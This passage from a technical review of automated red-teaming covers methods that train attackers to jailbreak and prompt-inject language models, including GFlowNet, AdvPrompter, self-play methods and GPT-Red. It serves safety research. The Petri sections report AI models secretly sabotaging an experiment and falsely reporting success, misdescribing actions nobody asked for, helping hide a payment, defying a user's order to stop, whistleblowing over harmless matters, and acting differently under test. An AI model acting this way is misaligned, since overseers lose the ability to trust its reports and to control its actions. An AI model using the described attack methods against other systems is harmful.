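To test whether the prompts help fix a model, the team fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma-2b-it for each method, using 1,024 of that method's prompts paired with refusals. They then attacked each tuned model with prompts from every method. The table leaves out REINFORCE and the novelty-reward method as attackers because both had a 0% success rate against every tuned model.

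| Safety tuning on prompts from | Few-shot attacks that worked | First-stage attacks that worked | Two-stage attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 18.31% | 11.57% | 85.16% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.50% | 11.93% | 92.27% |
| Few-shot prompting | 15.18% | 10.82% | 82.50% |
| REINFORCE | 17.21% | 11.09% | 81.07% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 17.68% | 11.13% | 88.07% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 1.68% | 0.74% | 3.75% |

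Only the two-stage prompts gave real protection, and scores on six tests of general ability hardly changed. The team credits the variety of the prompts. The REINFORCE result supports this, since training on about a thousand near-copies of one successful prompt did almost nothing to protect the model from other attacks.

The other comparisons are less clear, because the methods also supplied very different numbers of successful prompts. At the success rates measured on the untuned model, about 870 of the 1,024 two-stage prompts would have succeeded, compared with about 190 of the few-shot prompts and 120 of the first-stage ones. The remaining prompts in those sets taught the model to refuse requests it already handled safely. Tuning on equal numbers of successful prompts would have separated the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

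The 3.75% also comes from the attacker that wrote the tuning prompts. Nobody trained a new attacker against the tuned model, so the figure may understate the remaining weaknesses, as a similar test of Rainbow Teaming did.

### Many prompts about the same thing

Prompts can be far apart in cosine distance and still cover few subjects. *Active Attacks* reran the two-stage method on newer small models and found that its prompts clustered in a few categories of harm. The three examples it prints are all about finding out where somebody lives. The paper also sorted prompts into Llama Guard's categories and counted two prompts as different only if their categories differed. If nine-tenths of an attacker's prompts concern privacy and a tenth concern hate, 18% of pairs differ by this measure, however varied the wording. The GFlowNet attacker scored poorly on this measure.

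This narrowness limits safety tuning. A model tuned on the GFlowNet prompts still gave harmful replies to 31.28% of the prompts from another attacker, which had trained against a target whose weaknesses were being repaired during training. A model tuned on that other attacker's prompts gave harmful replies to 0.07% of the GFlowNet prompts.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) measured the repetition by grouping successful prompts with similar embeddings and counting the groups. Its GFlowNet baseline used Lee and colleagues' trajectory balance code, with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the attacker and its instruction-tuned version as the target. Of 1,024 prompts, 93.75% succeeded, but they formed only about 18 groups. Standard reinforcement learning with PPO had a 91.70% success rate and produced 3 groups. The paper mentions only trajectory balance training for the GFlowNet baseline, so its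 count may be for the first stage alone, and the second stage might have raised it.

Kwon and colleagues blame part of the repetition on Z. A poor estimate of Z makes every loss wrong, which can push the attacker into a narrow set of prompts. Their version compares two prompts at a time:

L(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) = (log [p<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>)/p<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>)] − log [R(x<sub>1</sub>)/R(x<sub>2</sub>)])<sup>2</sup>

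Z is the same for both prompts, so it cancels. The loss is zero when the attacker's probabilities for the two prompts have the same ratio as their rewards, such as 50% to 44% for rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. The ideal attacker is therefore the same as before. (Averaged over all pairs in a batch, this loss is twice the variance of log p<sub>θ</sub>(x) − log R(x). Bartoldson and colleagues give a loss that estimates Z from the batch, and it works out to that same variance, so the two differ only by a constant factor.)

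The second change is to how naturalness affects the score. Multiplying by the reference model's probability penalises long prompts and rare words such as names. Kwon and colleagues instead average the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a prompt. If that average is below a threshold, the prompt gets a score of zero. Otherwise it keeps its full judge score. The table shows how many distinct groups of successful attacks each combination found.

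| Naturalness term | Learned Z | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Reference model's probability | 14 | 20 |
| Threshold on the whole prompt's log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| Threshold on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Changing the naturalness term made a bigger difference than removing Z, which the paper presents as its central idea. With a learned Z, replacing the reference model's probability with a threshold raised the count from 14 to 67. Removing Z while keeping the old term raised it only to 20. Without any naturalness term, both versions drifted into gibberish, to which the judge gives moderate scores more or less at random.

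A third change makes the program ignore pairs of prompts whose rewards are nearly equal, since small differences in reward often come from chance variation in the target's replies. This raised the success rate from 82.9% to 92.2% and the number of groups from 108 to 121. In the main comparison, the full method averaged 134 groups at a success rate of 92.55%.

These prompts also worked on models that the attacker had not trained against. On OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, the successful prompts fell into 90 groups, compared with 6 for the original GFlowNet. (The paper's table gives the success rate there as 0.51%, but 90 groups require at least 90 successes among the 1,024 prompts, so the figure is presumably a fraction, meaning 51%.) On Llama-3.2-3B, the original GFlowNet had the higher average success rate, 32% against 15%, though both figures varied greatly between runs.

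### Attacks in Turkish

Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), from the telecom company Turkcell and Yıldız Technical University in Istanbul, applied the two-stage method to newer models and a second language in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*. They used Qwen3-1.7b as the attacker, Gemma3-4b as the target and Qwen3Guard-8b as the judge.

They examined the starting prompts that Lee and colleagues had used and found them repetitive and dominated by hate speech. They removed near-duplicates, which left 2,500 prompts, and added 600 of their own that try to manipulate the model. They then translated both the old and new collections into Turkish. The new collection gave better results in both languages, so the starting prompts affect the results even after the search.

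| Training | Success rate | Average judge score | Average similarity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts only | 8% | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Starting prompts, then both stages | 79% | 0.71 | 0.54 |

The two stages raised the success rate about tenfold and made the prompts somewhat less alike. The paper doesn't show how much each stage contributed. It acknowledges that the prompts are still too similar but argues that their high toxicity makes up for this. That argument is doubtful for a developer who wants material for safety tuning, as the REINFORCE attacker's 98.45% result showed.

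Turkish attacks succeeded more often than English ones against Gemma3-4b but were less varied. When Ozcam and colleagues tried both sets on the larger Gemma3-12b, the English attacks kept most of their success and the Turkish ones lost much of theirs. They attribute the loss to the lack of variety, but the experiment can't rule out that the larger model had better safety training in Turkish.

Replacing Qwen3Guard with Llama Guard 3 as the judge made the Turkish attacker succeed more often and write less varied prompts. It had the opposite effects on the English attacker. A tester who compared the two languages with only one of these judges could therefore mistake an effect of the judge for a weakness of the target.

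## Attackers that start from a response to be elicited, from 2024

The attackers described so far write a prompt and then learn from the reply. A tester can also choose a response first and then search for a prompt that produces it, which is known as the inverse problem. This approach suits failures that involve no harmful request, such as the model making a false claim.

### The prompt nobody would write

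The obvious approach is to look for the prompt x that maximises p(y | x), the probability of the response y given x. That prompt may be gibberish of the kind GCG finds, or an instruction to repeat y word for word. A developer learns little from either, because no ordinary user would write the gibberish, and the instruction shows only that the model can copy.

Bayes' rule gives a more useful quantity, the probability that somebody who received y had written x:

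p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

Here the prior, p(x), is how often people write the prompt x. The denominator is the same for every prompt, so only the numerator affects the ranking. Suppose y is a sentence about when a bridge opened, and only three prompts are possible.

| Prompt | p(y \| x) | p(x) | p(x \| y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0.95 | 10<sup>−60</sup> | almost 0% |
| Order to repeat the sentence | 0.90 | 10<sup>−14</sup> | 31% |
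| Question about the bridge | 0.02 | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 69% |

The question rarely elicits that exact sentence, but people ask it so much more often that it is the most likely explanation. Nobody knows the true p(x), so these methods use the probability a language model assigns to the prompt. The product is then almost the same as Lee and colleagues' reward, with p(y | x) in place of the judge's score and both temperatures set to 1.

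### AdvPrompter

An early method of this kind came from Meta. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained an attacker to write a short addition to a harmful request. The response to be elicited is only an opening, a few words in which the target agrees to help, on the assumption that a model that starts by agreeing will usually carry on. For a request x, an addition q and an opening y, the attacker should make this loss small:

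−Σ<sub>t</sub> (1/t) log p<sub>target</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | x, q, y<sub><t</sub>) − λ log p<sub>base</sub>(q | x)

The first term is small when the target is likely to produce the opening. The token at position t has weight 1/t, so the first token counts ten times as much as the tenth. Early tokens get more weight because they strongly influence the rest of the response. The second term is small when the addition reads naturally, as measured by the probability an ordinary language model assigns it. If λ were 1 and all the tokens counted equally, the addition with the lowest loss would be the most probable one under Bayes' rule. The team set λ to 100 for most targets, which gives far more weight to readability.

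Training alternates between two steps:

1. **Search.** The attacker proposes 48 possible next tokens for each unfinished addition. The program calculates the loss for each, keeps four of the extended additions, favouring those with a low loss, and continues up to 30 tokens.
2. **Training.** The program stores the finished additions and fine-tunes the attacker to imitate them, giving priority to those that jailbroke the target.

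A better attacker proposes better tokens, so the search finds better additions, and imitating those improves the attacker further. At first the search produced worse additions than AutoDAN, a method that uses the target's internals (and is unrelated to the genetic algorithm of the same name). Late in training, it matched or beat AutoDAN while testing about a fortieth as many candidates per token. The team also tried PPO, but it didn't produce an effective attacker.

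Calculating the loss requires the probability that the target gives to a chosen opening for its response. This takes less than white-box access, but text replies alone don't provide it. The team therefore had to attack GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with an attacker trained on the open model Vicuna-13B and rely on its attacks transferring.

The attacker's main advantage was speed. Once trained, it wrote an addition in one or two seconds, compared with at least 20 minutes for GCG and AutoDAN. Training took about 16 hours on two data-centre chips for a target with 7 billion parameters, so it saves time overall after roughly 50 prompts, ignoring differences in hardware. Its individual prompts were less reliable than GCG's. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded on 99.1% of the training requests with one optimised prompt each, while the trained attacker succeeded on 56.7% with its first try and 93.3% within ten. On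 requests it had not trained on, the attacker succeeded within ten tries on 87.5% for Vicuna-7B but only 7.7% for Llama-2-7B.

Those figures are mainly of historical interest, since the targets date from 2023 and the judge only checked for phrases typical of refusals. In one case, the addition turned a harmful request into a request for safety advice, and the harmless answer counted as a success. With a stricter judge, the 87.5% fell to 72.8%.

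### Learning to run the target backwards

AdvPrompter always aims at a response that agrees to help. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained an attacker, which they call an investigator, that takes any response as its input and writes a prompt for it. Training maximises

average log p<sub>target</sub>(y | x) + β<sub>1</sub> × entropy − β<sub>2</sub> × cross-entropy

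The entropy term rewards variety, and the cross-entropy term penalises prompts to which a language model assigns low probability. If β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub> are both 1, the best possible attacker generates each prompt with the probability given by Bayes' rule.

**Supervised training.** Getting a response to a prompt is easier than finding a prompt for a given response, so the team sent the target many ordinary prompts, recorded its responses, and trained the attacker to predict each prompt from its response. This teaches the attacker something close to p(x | y), because the prompts come from ordinary text and the responses from the target. The method works less well for responses that rarely occur in those pairs, such as threats.

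**Preference optimisation.** The attacker next writes several prompts for each response it is meant to elicit. The program compares these in pairs to see which prompt makes the target more likely to give the response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the attacker to raise the probability of the better prompt relative to the worse one. Mode collapse recurs here, with some attackers learning mainly to tell the target to repeat the response.

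**Later rounds.** To find other strategies, the team trained more attackers, each starting again from the supervised model, with the reward

log p<sub>target</sub>(y | x) − λ log p<sub>earlier</sub>(x | y)

where p<sub>earlier</sub> is the average of the attackers from earlier rounds. Suppose λ is 0.5. An order to repeat the response works 90% of the time, and the earlier attackers write it 20% of the time, so its reward is −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7. A new prompt works only 30% of the time, but the earlier attackers would write it once in 10,000 tries, so its reward is −1.2 + 4.6 = 3.4. The new attacker therefore learns to write the new prompt. This procedure is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 optimisation method.

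### Exact sentences and harmful requests

Li and colleagues first tested the method on ordinary web text, using 4,096 passages that Llama-3.1 8B had written as continuations of known prompts. The first round of DPO made the passages more probable but cut the attacker's entropy from 0.90 to 0.40. Attackers from later rounds used other strategies, such as listing relevant facts before the passage or writing text that leads into it. When the team picked the best of several prompts for each passage, the four attackers together did better than any one alone.

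The team then tried to make the same model say 574 harmful sentences, word for word, and comply with 50 harmful requests. For the requests, the attacker aimed at an opening that agrees to help, as in AdvPrompter. Because a response can open this way without being harmful, the reward also included a judge's verdict on whether the response was harmful. The attacker wrote 25 prompts for each sentence or request, and the team tested the one that made the response most probable.

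| Attacker | Sentences elicited | Entropy | Requests broken | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 2.6% | 0.35 | 42% | 0.33 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | 98.8% | 0.11 | 98% | 0.30 |
| Round 2 | 95.3% | 0.48 | 88% | 0.29 |
| Round 3 | 97.6% | 0.64 | 80% | 0.39 |
| Round 4 | 98.1% | 1.70 | 86% | 0.55 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 100% for the DPO attacker on the same 50 requests.)

For exact sentences, the rise in entropy overstates how much the strategy changed. The paper's examples from all four rounds contain the sentence and tell the target to repeat it, in increasingly garbled wording. The prior doesn't rule out such prompts, as the bridge example showed, and they make the 98.8% figure a weak sign of danger. The strategy changed more for harmful requests, where the attacks moved from villainous personas to asking for a single short example. But a one-line example is probably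 much less useful to a criminal than a full answer, and the judge that counted the successes produced some false positives.

The attacker trained against Llama-3.1 8B also succeeded on 98% of the requests against Llama-3.3 70B and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 16% when the attack was sent as a user message and 28% when it was placed in the system prompt. The supervised stage had used WildChat, one of the chat logs used in WildTeaming. When the team replaced WildChat with conversations written entirely by models, the attacker still succeeded on every request against Llama-3.1 8B, but its success rate fell to 0% on Claude and, on GPT-4o, to 8% with user messages and 0% with system prompts. The attacks that worked on the commercial models may therefore have relied largely on jailbreaks that people had already written.

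### From a sentence to a description

A developer who worries about false statements doesn't care about their exact wording. Li and colleagues therefore let the tester specify a question about the response, such as whether it supports a particular misconception, and the answer a judge should give. One model writes a response that fits this description, and a second writes a prompt to elicit that response. Training a single attacker directly on the judge's score worked much worse.

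The team built 3,600 descriptions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer wrongly. To elicit the belief that red makes bulls angry, for example, the attacker asked what cues matadors use, and the target mentioned the colour of the cape. The attackers from all the rounds together succeeded on 85.2% of the descriptions, with 25 tries at each. Supervised training alone reached 81.7%, so the later stages added little here.

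Llama-3.1 8B was both the target and the judge, and some of the successes are doubtful. In one, the attacker wrote a first-person account of turning into a vampire, and the target replied in the same style. The reply counted as support for the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, though a reader might well take it as fiction. The team reports that attackers sometimes exploited the judges.

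### Petri's simulated conversations

Some failures can't be elicited with one prompt. A model may flatter a user only after several messages, or deceive its employer only when it has tools and a reason to. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, looks for such failures in whole conversations. A person writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation and what to look for in it, and the attacker, an ordinary language model with no special training, works out the rest.

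Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* uses the example of a user at the start of a manic episode who wants support for a reckless plan. An audit has four parts:

1. The auditor, Petri's attacker model, writes the target's standing instructions and a first message. It can also invent tools for the target, such as email or a file system.
2. The target replies. If it uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result, so no real code runs.
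3. The auditor reads the reply and continues, or returns to an earlier point and tries something else. The target then has no memory of the abandoned branch, but the auditor does. If the target urges the manic user to get help, for instance, the auditor can go back and describe the plan in milder terms.
4. A judge reads the whole transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sycophancy, citing specific messages. It also rates the audit itself, for example on whether the scenario was plausible.

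Anthropic's *Petri* reports a first large test of 111 seeds against 14 models. The audits elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight, help with misuse, and whistleblowing, in which a model reports its own organisation without being asked. Some models tried to report plainly harmless "wrongdoing", such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that these models were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. Testing with a collection of harmful requests would not reveal this fault, because it appears when the user asks for nothing wrong.

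Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seeds to 181. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions that nobody had requested and then misdescribing them when questioned. Version 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic transferred the project to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The new version separates the auditor and the target in the software, so users can change either one.

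The most detailed findings are in Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one scenario, the target works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of those runs, it replaced the approved data with zeros, reported success, and admitted the change only when asked directly. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never did, though most sometimes interfered openly. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a $35,000 payment from investors.

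The team had repeatedly revised the sabotage scenario while testing it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the rates can't be used to rank the models. A different version might have elicited sabotage from the others.

### What the audits miss

Petri has no formula for the prior, but it has the same problem. An auditor can raise the chance of bad behaviour by inventing a situation that no deployed model would meet, and a target that recognises the test may behave differently. Petri 2.0 therefore added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and Anthropic revised the seeds so that chances to misbehave came later and among routine material. Several models then took fewer drastic actions of their own accord. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some of them had missed the opportunity, so a low score may not reflect better behaviour.

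In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the target model criticise several drafts of each auditor message and pick the one that looked most like real use. When shown one of these audits beside a real conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the audit more realistic 26% of the time, compared with 10% for ordinary Petri audits.

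The more realistic audits also found different failures. Sonnet 4.6 refused in ordinary audits, where the harm tended to be stated openly, but it often went along when the harm was part of routine work and built up gradually, even after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored better in the realistic audits. Many of its bad results in ordinary audits had come from drastic acts such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits didn't set up the extreme situations that triggered them. Some audits of GPT-5.5 also strayed from their seeds, but its scores improved even in those that didn't.

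The team also tried using the extra computation for longer audits with more branches. The worst branch of each audit contained more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits did, but was less realistic. This is again the trade-off in Bayes' rule between how strongly a situation provokes the failure and how likely that situation is to occur. Choosing the worst of several branches also raises the score by itself, much as extra tries raise a success rate. Two language models scored the concerning behaviour, and the team did not check their scores against human ratings.

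The length of an audit can also affect its result. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare versions of GPT-4.1 trained on differently filtered data. The paper's own filter gave a slightly better score than no filter in audits of up to 30 turns (2.91 against 2.95, where lower is better), but a slightly worse score in audits of up to 10. Differences this small are weak evidence in either direction.

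An untrained auditor may also be too mild to imitate a determined criminal. Song and Qi (2026) argue in *ANCHOR* that auditors like Petri's either refuse to play the criminal or fail to get the target to do harmful work. They trained an auditor for the role.

### Failures nobody has described

All of these searches begin with a description of the behaviour to look for, so somebody has to supply the y in Bayes' rule. Li and colleagues' attacker needs a response or a question for the judge, and Petri needs a seed. Bloom, a companion tool, writes the scenarios itself, but Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* explains that a person must still name the behaviour to test. Once developers have a description, they can measure the failure and test a remedy. Anthropic did this with ten known failures, using Petri to check that fixes found by AI agents also worked outside the tests used to develop them.

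Petri can find some unexpected failures, because the auditor improvises and the judge also scores how concerning the target's behaviour is overall. One scenario can produce opposite failures. In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 sometimes acted against the founder, sending information from his laptop to a lawyer and warning investors after he had told it to stop. But people chose the situations, and Lynch and colleagues read the transcripts by hand to find their main cases.

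Discovery in the full sense means finding a problem without being told what it is. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an Anthropic agent that investigates a model in which researchers planted a hidden goal. The agent can talk to the model, analyse data and examine the model's internals. In one example, it hypothesised that the model recommended bottled water too often, then tested this and confirmed it. *AuditBench* (2026) runs a similar agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, to see which tools help it uncover hidden behaviours.

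Researchers planted the behaviour that these agents look for, so they can score the agents' answers. Developers testing an ordinary model have no known answer to check against, so if an agent finds nothing, they can't tell whether the model is sound or the agent missed a problem.

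## Attackers trained against changing defenders, 2025 to 2026

Most of the attackers described so far trained against a fixed target. Such an attacker learns the target's current weaknesses, and much of what it learned becomes useless once the developer repairs them. The repair can also seem more effective than it is. After the Rainbow Teaming researchers tuned Llama 2 on their archived attacks, similar attacks almost never worked, but 39% of the prompts from a new search did.

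Suppose a target has three weaknesses, and the tactics that exploit them work 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. An attacker that trains only for success settles on the first tactic. If the developer fixes that weakness, the attacker's success rate drops to zero, although two weaknesses remain. In self-play, the attacker and a defender train against each other, so the defender learns to resist the first tactic while the attacker is still training. Once that tactic works less than 60% of the time, the second one earns more reward, so the attacker switches to it, and later to the third.

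The attacker and defender can also cycle through the same tactics. While the defender learns to resist a new tactic, it may forget how to resist an earlier one, which the attacker can then use again. The attacker's success rate during training therefore doesn't show whether either side is improving. To find out, a tester has to try new attackers on old defenders and old attackers on new defenders.

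### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model to play both sides. Each round of their method, Self-RedTeam, has five steps:

1. The model, acting as the attacker, receives a plain prompt, which may be harmful or harmless.
2. It reasons in private, then rewrites the prompt. A harmful prompt should become less obvious but keep its intent, and a harmless one should come to look dangerous.
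3. The same model, now acting as the defender, receives the rewritten prompt without the attacker's reasoning. It also reasons in private before it responds.
4. A judge decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal.
5. The training program updates the model on the results of both roles.

The defender earns one reward for a harmless response and another for refusing only when it should. The attacker's reward for the outcome is the opposite of the defender's. The table shows the defender's total if each reward is worth 1 point.

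| Prompt | Response | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |

Without the harmless prompts, the defender could win every round by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping harmful prompts harmful and harmless ones harmless, so the defender keeps seeing both kinds. Because one model learns both roles from opposite rewards, the program standardises the rewards for each role separately, a step the team found critical.

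Liu and colleagues also prove a result about where such training would end. They treat it as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

min<sub>attacker</sub> max<sub>defender</sub> average r(x, y)

Here r(x, y) is the judge's score, between −1 and 1, for response y to prompt x. A harmful response scores below 0, and a bare refusal scores 0. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. The theorem is that the defender's response to every possible prompt is safe at this equilibrium.

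The defender could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. If some prompt still drew a harmful response, the attacker could do better by sending that prompt every time, which would push the defender's average below 0. The two would therefore not be at equilibrium.

This is a reason to train both sides, but it doesn't guarantee that a real model is safe. The judge decides what is safe, so a harmful response that it misses counts as safe. The team acknowledges that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. The rewards in the table also differ from those in the proof, since refusing a harmful prompt earns more than 0.

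The team trained five models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and compared self-play with training an attacker against a fixed defender. Tava's study lacked this comparison. The attacker trained against a fixed defender wrote varied prompts at first, but they later clustered around a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even though it kept receiving different requests. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more varied, measured by their embeddings.

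That measure depends more on a prompt's subject than on its tactic, as Song and colleagues found with CoFiBreak. The attacker with a fixed defender turned unrelated requests into requests about the same few subjects, so self-play's advantage may come partly from its attacker keeping to the request it was given. Tava's attackers became less varied even though their defender was also training, so a changing defender doesn't always prevent mode collapse.

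The defenders improved more clearly. On models that already had safety training, self-play cut attack success rates by up to 95% across 14 safety tests. This figure is relative, so a fall from 20% to 1% would be a 95% cut. Training on the game's rewards alone tended to make the model worse at open-ended conversation, so the team also fine-tuned it on its own ordinary responses during the game.

### Training the judge too

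Self-RedTeam's judge doesn't change, so the attacker and defender can both adapt to its mistakes. If it fails to recognise a kind of harmful response, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender has no reason to stop giving it. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the judge as well. The attacker, defender and judge are separate models that train in turn, each while the other two stay fixed.

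The attacker started with 1,800 prompts, made by rewriting 200 HarmBench requests with nine techniques. It earned a reward for each model it broke, whether the defender or a model from another family, and another for keeping the meaning of the request. It lost reward if the prompt resembled earlier successes in wording or meaning.

The defender loses a point if the judge classes its response as harmful, gets nothing for a bare refusal and earns a point for a response that is both safe and helpful. In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, the defender gets the highest reward for refusing a harmful prompt.

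To train the judge, Tan and colleagues had several other models vote on whether each response was safe, then had more models vote on whether it was helpful. The responses come from the latest rounds between the attacker and its targets, so the judge is trained on current attacks. But this training can't correct a mistake that most of the voting models share, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that different judges' errors overlap.

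The table shows how often the 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded before and after 16 turns of training. GPT-5.2 judged whether the attacks succeeded. It was not the judge used in training, so the improvement can't come only from exploiting that judge.

| Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 60% | 90% |

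After ten turns, a standard set of jailbreaks (JailbreakBench) succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter defender 4.6% of the time, down from 31.5%. Scores on four tests of general ability changed by at most 2.6 points across the three sizes of defender, rising about as often as they fell.

The judge's accuracy also rose steadily on a test set of 3,000 responses. But the team kept only responses that two labelling methods gave the same label, which left out many of the ambiguous cases that are hardest to judge.

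### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, published in July 2026, applies self-play on a far larger scale. OpenAI trained it mainly on prompt injection, and less on jailbreaks. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else, such as a web page, an email or a file. In a direct injection, a user writes a message to try to override the developer's rules.

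OpenAI built the training scenarios from ordinary tasks it already uses to train its agents, such as searching the web, reading email or editing code. A program interrupts the agent partway through a task and lets the attacker change something the agent is about to read. As OpenAI adds new tasks, it can convert them into scenarios too.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and trained against many defenders. Each round has seven steps:

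1. The program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of the defenders.
2. It picks the place where the attacker may write, usually the result of one tool call, and a goal, such as getting the defender to send simulated private data to an outsider. It also gives the attacker some of the information that a real attacker might have, such as the user's latest message.
3. The attacker writes drafts, tests them on the defender and submits one final attack. The program discards the defender's responses to the drafts.
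4. The program checks that the final attack is valid. An invalid attack gets a reward of 0.
5. The program puts the attack in its place, and the defender resumes the task from that point.
6. The program calculates a reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both the attacker and the defender.

### Void attacks

The check in step 4 keeps the attacker from winning in ways that would be impossible outside training. Someone who controls a web page can change its text, but can't change how the defender's search tool works or edit the user's instructions to the agent. GPT-Red is therefore allowed to alter only one tool result or a few unprivileged files. Language models and ordinary code check each attack against such limits. Some scenarios also restrict the attack's length or require it to match the format of a real tool result.

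The program also rejects jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a translation or some other superficial change, because the response would give the user nothing new. It rejects jailbreak conversations that no real user would plausibly have. When an attack replaces a document with an image, the image must preserve the facts the defender needs for its task.

Earlier methods penalized attackers for unnatural wording, which they measured with a reference model. That penalty doesn't stop an attacker from placing fluent text where no outsider could write, so GPT-Red needs these checks. OpenAI reports that its staff examined the checks and found them highly effective, but it gives no error rate.

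### Rewards that don't mirror each other

In most of the injection scenarios, the attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. The table shows which side gets a reward.

| | Defender finishes the task | Defender doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | Attacker | Attacker |
| Attack fails | Defender | Neither |

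If the attacker's and defender's rewards were exact opposites, the attacker would be rewarded whenever the defender failed to finish its task. It could then fill a web page with junk that stalls the defender and never learn to steal anything. If the defender were rewarded only for resisting the attack, it could stop work at the first sign of an attack and score as well as a defender that ignored the injection and kept working.

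Some rewards are still symmetrical, so one side gains when the other loses. In direct injections, code can often check whether the defender broke a rule, such as never revealing a secret number. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the response comes to the most harmful possible answer, and the attacker tries to raise this score while the defender tries to lower it.

### Testing drafts on the defender

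In step 3, the attacker has a terminal and a tool for querying the defender. It saves a draft as a file, and the tool puts the draft in the chosen place, runs the defender and returns a record of what the defender did. The attacker can then edit part of the file without rewriting the rest, or write a small program to produce variations. GPT-Red can decide when to revise, branch or start again, whereas in PAIR and TAP researchers fixed the search procedure in advance.

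The tool sometimes also returns token probabilities and comments from judge models, which an outsider attacking a finished product would rarely see. This information helps the attacker learn, but its success rates are therefore those of an unusually well-informed attacker.

OpenAI tested whether an attacker with no special training for the job does better when it sees the result of each attack before writing the next. The attacker sent either a number of independent attacks or the same number in sequence, with feedback after each. The attack success rate, meaning the share of tasks on which at least one attack worked, was higher when the attacks were sent in sequence, and the advantage was clearest when there were many queries.

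This differs from PAIR's 2023 result, where success was most likely on the first or second try and longer streams stopped making progress. The newer attacker is far more capable, and it sees everything the defender did instead of only a refusal. Its task was also different, since it was trying to make the defender break a developer's rule. Any of these differences could explain why revising now helps more.

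### Evidence that self-play helps

OpenAI studied the effect of self-play in smaller experiments on direct injections. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new type of attack, fell as the defender learned to resist it, and then rose again. The attacker tried crude attempts to override the rules early on and only later found more elaborate attacks, including text made to look like the defender's own reasoning.

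The company then compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could test its drafts, and one trained by self-play. Training against the self-play attacker produced the most robust defender on held-out tests, and did so fastest.

The team also checked whether the attacker forgot how to beat old defenders as it learned to beat new ones. They saved copies of both models during training and tested each attacker against each defender. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, early and late, so they had not forgotten. An attacker trained against an unchanging defender did well against that defender but worse against others, and was more prone to mode collapse. The paper gives no figures for this last result.

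In preliminary runs, attackers that faced a single changing defender often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore used a group of defenders that resisted different attacks, so the attacker had to work out each one's weaknesses.

In a test of this idea, an early version of the attacker trained against nine defenders. The team then took the attacks that worked on each defender and tried them on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had fitted them to particular defenders. The defenders were frozen, so this is evidence for training against several defenders, but not evidence for letting them change. Tan and colleagues also used several targets, but for nearly the opposite purpose, since their attacker gets a higher reward for a prompt that works on all of them.

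### GPT-Red and human testers

OpenAI compared models with human testers on scenarios from a public competition on indirect prompt injection held in late 2025. It removed the testers' attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the testers when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts, but GPT-Red did best.

Much of the lead over human testers therefore comes from being able to test drafts, which helped even a model without GPT-Red's training. The training also helped, since GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 after the same number of tests and tended to run more of them.

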